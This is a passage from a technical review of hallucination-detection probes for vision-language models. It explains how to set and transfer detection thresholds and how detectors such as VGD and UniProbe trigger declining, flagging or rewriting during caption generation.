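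The observer also has to stay exactly the same. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran an observer at a different numerical precision than in training, the AUROC dropped by between 0.02 and 0.16. They expect a probe to fail completely on a different observer, but did not test this.

Some evidence suggests that a probe can detect hallucinations in a caption from the hidden states of a VLM that did not generate it. On the COCO captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B that Zhang and colleagues used, a last-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.723 on LLaVA's own hidden states and 0.771 on those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But both probes were trained on LLaVA's captions, so the experiment does not test whether they work on captions from another model.

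A direct test would have several VLMs write descriptions of the same images, train a probe on one reader model's hidden states using descriptions from all but one of the writers, and evaluate it on the remaining writer's descriptions of new images. Researchers should report results separately for each writer, because pooling writers with different hallucination rates can raise the AUROC. In Rathmayr and colleagues' best case, the AUROC was 0.894 for all six writers together but averaged 0.857 within writers.

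## Setting a threshold and acting on the score

A system that acts on a probe's scores needs a threshold, and some papers leave users to choose it. *VisER* (2026), for example, defines a threshold for its grounding scores but reports only AUROC and AUPRC.

Two probes with the same AUROC can suit different uses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 object mentions are hallucinated. Probe A scores 60 of the hallucinations above every grounded mention, but can't separate the other 40 from the grounded ones. Probe B scores 540 of the grounded mentions below every hallucination, but can't separate the other 360 from the hallucinations. Both have an AUROC of 0.80.

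If a system deletes the 60 mentions its probe scores as riskiest, it removes 60 hallucinations and no real objects with probe A, but about 13 hallucinations and 47 real objects with probe B. If people instead check the 460 riskiest mentions by hand, they find all 100 hallucinations with probe B but only about 77 with probe A.

### How often a flag is right

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe that Duan and colleagues trained for MiniGPT-4 caught about 20% of the hallucinations. The share of its flags that are right depends on how common hallucinations are:

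| Hallucinated per 1,000 mentions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 200 | 7 or 8 | 87% |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 9 | 69% |
| 40 | 8 | 32 | 9 or 10 | 45% |

A hallucination rate of 25% is close to LLaVA-1.5-7B's for first mentions, and 10% is about what Duan and colleagues found for MiniGPT-4. In the blind check of Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, the judge twice found the object absent for about 4% of mentions. The same probe thus becomes less reliable as VLMs improve, even if it ranks mentions equally well.

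The general rule is

odds that a flag is right = (true-positive rate / false-positive rate) × h / (1 − h)

where h is the share of mentions that are hallucinated. With h = 0.1, the odds are 20 × 1/9 = 2.2, which gives 69%.

The best threshold also depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let F be the cost of acting on a real object and M the cost of leaving a hallucination in the text. If a mention has probability p of being hallucinated, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when

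p > F / (F + M).

If missing a hallucination is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.2, and if a false alarm that removes a real object is four times as bad as missing a hallucination, it should be 0.8. These thresholds are right only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 20 of every 100 mentions with a score of 0.2 are hallucinated.

### Why a threshold fails elsewhere

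A probe's probabilities can be accurate on one dataset and badly wrong on another. One cause is a change in the hallucination rate, which distorts the probabilities just as training on balanced classes does. If they were accurate when 25% of mentions were hallucinated, and the rate is now 5%, a score of 0.70 means a probability of 0.27.

Scores can also shift when a probe moves to a new model. If w·h + b rises by 2 for every mention, a mention that would have scored 0.20 scores 0.65, and a threshold of 0.5 flags it.

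Differences between real systems can be much larger, as Wang and Lai found with P(yes). *Generate, but Verify* (2025) describes REVERSE, a VLM fine-tuned to mark each phrase as "confident" or "unconfident" and to rewrite a phrase if the probability of "unconfident" is too high. Yang and colleagues list its AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5-7B at two thresholds, 0.003 and 0.0003. Using the lower threshold reduces the share of invented objects from 6.0% to 4.0%, but it also reduces the share of objects in the pictures that the captions mention from 52.2% to 26.9%, a drop that can't be predicted from the thresholds alone.

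### Three ways to set the threshold

| Method | Labels needed | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Hallucinated and grounded mentions | The accuracy of the probabilities | How well the probe ranks |
| Fixed false-positive rate | Grounded mentions only | The share of real objects flagged | How many hallucinations the probe misses |
| Quantile of recent scores | None | The share of all mentions flagged | Both kinds of error |

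Recalibration fits a small correction to labelled mentions from the new model or dataset. A common version is

p′ = σ(az + c)

where z is the probe's original log-odds and a and c are two new numbers. If only the hallucination rate has changed, adjusting c is enough. As long as a is positive, the order of the mentions and the AUROC stay the same. Two numbers need far fewer labels than a new probe, but 300 mentions at a hallucination rate of 4% would still contain only about 12 hallucinations.

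The corrected probabilities are accurate only if the correction has the right form and future mentions resemble the labelled ones. Recalibration also reproduces systematic labelling errors, so if CHAIR supplies the labels, p′ estimates the probability that CHAIR will label a mention as hallucinated.

The second method fixes the false-positive rate using grounded mentions alone. Researchers score n grounded mentions and use the k-th highest score as the threshold. A new grounded mention from the same source then has a k / (n + 1) chance of scoring above the threshold, assuming no ties. With 999 grounded mentions, the tenth-highest score gives a rate of 1%. A 1% rate requires at least 99 mentions, but with so few, the actual rate could be far from 1%, because 1% is an average over all the samples the researchers might have drawn.

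This guarantee still holds if the hallucination rate changes, provided that real objects get similar scores. It can fail if the new photographs are harder or a new prompt changes the order of the objects. *TruthLens*, whose score is higher for real objects, sets its threshold at a true-positive rate of 95%. If real objects are the positive class, 5% of them are wrongly flagged as hallucinations, which is a false-positive rate of 5% for hallucination detection.

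Wang and Lai's quantile rule needs no labels because it refuses a fixed share q of mentions. If the n stored mentions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, then

q − 1/(n + 1) ≤ probability of refusal ≤ q + 1/(n + 1).

In 18 test runs, the actual share of mentions refused stayed within 3.3 percentage points of the target. But the rule does not control errors, as Wang and Lai acknowledge. Suppose a detector ranks 1,000 mentions perfectly and refuses 20% of them. If 250 are hallucinated, it removes 200 hallucinations and no real objects. If only 40 are hallucinated, it removes those 40 and 160 real objects.

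A quantile threshold can also adapt in the wrong direction. If a dirty camera lens makes the VLM hallucinate twice as often, a fixed threshold would produce more refusals. A quantile threshold instead rises with the scores to keep the share of refusals constant, so it lets more hallucinations through.

### Matching the action to the moment

A system can take an action only if the probe reads the model early enough, and the actions differ in what a false alarm costs:

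| Action | When the probe reads | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | Last prompt token | The user loses a correct answer |
| Pass to a stronger model | Last prompt token | An unnecessary call to that model |
| Flag a word | Object word or end of caption | An unnecessary warning |
| Back up and rewrite | Object word or the token before it | A real object, and perhaps the text after it |
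| Choose among captions | After each set of alternatives | A less complete description |

Passing a question to a stronger model is often better than declining it. In the earlier example with the probe that Kogilathota and colleagues trained for Molmo, the system declined about 185 of 1,000 questions and still gave 25 hallucinated answers. If a stronger model answered those 185 questions and hallucinated on 30% of them, the total would rise to about 80, compared with 125 for Molmo alone, but every question would get an answer. Passing questions on reduces hallucinations relative to Molmo alone as long as the stronger model hallucinates on fewer than 54% of the flagged questions, which is Molmo's rate on them. The stronger model's rate has to be measured on the flagged questions, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another.

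Flagging suspect words works even if a probe raises a moderate number of false alarms, because sighted readers can check the picture. For a blind user, who can't, a false warning about an object is nearly as bad as leaving the object out of the description.

The scale of the scores matters less when a system chooses among captions of the same image. If the system compares average risks, a shift that affects every caption equally does not change their order. Summing the risks favours captions that name fewer objects. HaloProbe's beam search does need a threshold, because it counts the mentions that the detector classifies as hallucinated.

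A system that rewrites text has to choose how far to go back. *HALMES* cites several studies in which the trigger for a hallucination appeared in the words before the object. If Wang and Lai's system has to refuse again in the same sentence, it returns to the start of the noun phrase. When it went back only one word each time, LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 100 COCO images contained 40 hallucinations instead of 9. But going back one word also kept 9 to 21 more real objects on three of the four combinations of model and dataset that Wang and Lai tested.

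When the system blocks a hallucinated object, the model may replace it with another hallucination. In one of Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, the system blocked "toaster", which was not in the image, and then blocked "oven" and "microwave". The model next generated "blender", which passed because it was not on the list of objects to check.

### VGD

Yang and colleagues' Verifier-Guided Decoding (VGD) combines a fixed false-positive rate with rewriting. Its verifier is their sparse logistic regression, which uses attention and output confidence, not hidden states. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it has 2,051 inputs: two from each of 1,024 attention heads and three measures of confidence. They fitted it to 4,031 CHAIR-labelled mentions, using an L1 penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many of the weights to zero.

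During generation, VGD works as follows:

1. It waits until the model has completed an object name, then computes the risk score.
2. If the score is above the threshold, it restores the model's stored computations from just before the name.
3. It bans the name and its synonyms, and the model continues from there.
4. It repeats this for later objects, with at most 40 rewrites per caption.

The threshold keeps a chosen share of the grounded mentions in the calibration data. Keeping 90% means a false-positive rate of 10%, and keeping 70% means a rate of 30%. The results were:

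| Model | Grounded mentions kept | COCO captions with an invented object | Invented share, AMBER | Objects covered, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No verifier | 50.0% | 7.8% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90% | 34.8% | 4.4% | 50.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70% | 13.4% | 2.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | No verifier | 27.4% | 7.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90% | 15.8% | 1.9% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 40.4% |
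| Shikra-7B | No verifier | 53.4% | 11.4% | 51.1% |
| Shikra-7B | 90% | 20.2% | 4.3% | 47.4% |
| Shikra-7B | 70% | 10.4% | 3.4% | 37.3% |

With LLaVA, VGD keeps 99.6% of the original coverage, the figure that Yang and colleagues emphasise. At the same setting, Qwen2-VL loses 19% of its coverage, nearly twice the 10% that the threshold was meant to allow. The thresholds come from COCO captions, so real objects may score differently on AMBER. Rewriting also changes everything after the rejected word, including objects that the verifier would have accepted. The stricter setting is a poor choice for Qwen2-VL on AMBER because it lowers the share of invented objects by only 0.1 points and coverage by another 15 points.

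The verifier does not rely mainly on position or the kind of object. With only those two inputs, its AUROC is 0.794, compared with 0.935 for the full set of inputs, and it still reaches 0.882 among mentions of the same category at similar positions.

VGD also provides a real example of AUROC understating an improvement at the chosen threshold. In a version with an L2 penalty, adding image attention as a further input raised the AUROC only from 0.887 to 0.892, but the share of invented objects on AMBER fell from 6.3% to 4.7% with the same 90% rule and nearly the same coverage. The extra input presumably helped most near the threshold, a region that accounts for only a small part of the AUROC.

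Yang and colleagues then applied LLaVA's verifier and thresholds unchanged to 4,500 images from NoCaps, a captioning dataset with many objects outside COCO's categories. They scored the captions against human-verified labels. With 90% of grounded mentions kept, the share of captions naming an absent object fell from 8.9% to 7.9%, a much smaller relative reduction than on COCO. Coverage hardly changed. Keeping 70% reduced the share to 5.0%, but coverage fell from 20.0% to 15.5%. At the 90% setting, VGD revised only 15% of the NoCaps captions. In a timing test, captions took 1.61 times as long to generate with VGD as with ordinary decoding.

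### UniProbe

*UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom et al., 2026), developed largely at NVIDIA, detects hallucinations using both hidden states and attention. It treats the VLM's computation as a graph. The nodes are all the response tokens, plus the image patches and question tokens that receive the most attention from the response. Each node holds the hidden state from one chosen layer, and image nodes also hold their position in the picture. Edges connect each response token to the patches, question tokens and earlier response tokens it attends to most.

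Three kinds of layer process this graph in alternation:

- A graph neural network passes information along the edges, using different weights for image, question and response nodes.
- A vision transformer combines information across the grid of image patches.
- A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes a sequence step by step, combines information along the response.

A linear classifier then gives every response token a probability of hallucination. For finished text, the GRU runs in both directions. During generation it runs only forwards, so each score depends only on the text so far. If a score exceeds the threshold, the system rejects the token, bans the first piece of the word and has the model generate another. This ban can be too broad, because if "handbag" starts with the piece "hand", the model can't write "handle" at that point either.

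The public benchmarks for this task mostly contain text from VLMs other than the one the detector will monitor. One of them, *MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues), covers 12 types of hallucination at the token level. To adapt the detector to the monitored VLM, Samuel and colleagues have that VLM caption some Objects365 images. They then use CHAIR to label the objects and train the detector further on the result. This requires no new annotation, but the detector can learn CHAIR's miscounts.

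On POPE, UniProbe has an F1 of 63.1 for object hallucination, compared with 41.0 for the best earlier detector. That F1 could mean that precision and recall are both 63%, or that one is 50% and the other 86%. A system that deletes objects needs high precision, while one that sends answers for review needs high recall. It is also hard to attribute the gain to the graph without comparing UniProbe with a regularised logistic regression trained on the same layer and examples.

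During generation, UniProbe reduces object hallucinations by up to 55% and takes 1.06 times as long as ordinary decoding. This is far less overhead than VGD's, although the time spent rewriting depends on how many words each system rejects. Samuel and colleagues report that caption quality does not fall, with a SPICE score of 0.222 compared with 0.214 for ordinary captions. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human reference captions. Removing an invented object raises the score and losing a real one lowers it, so the two effects can cancel out. Wang and Lai count the real objects their system loses at each threshold. The same count for UniProbe would show how many correct descriptions it removes to reach the 55% reduction.
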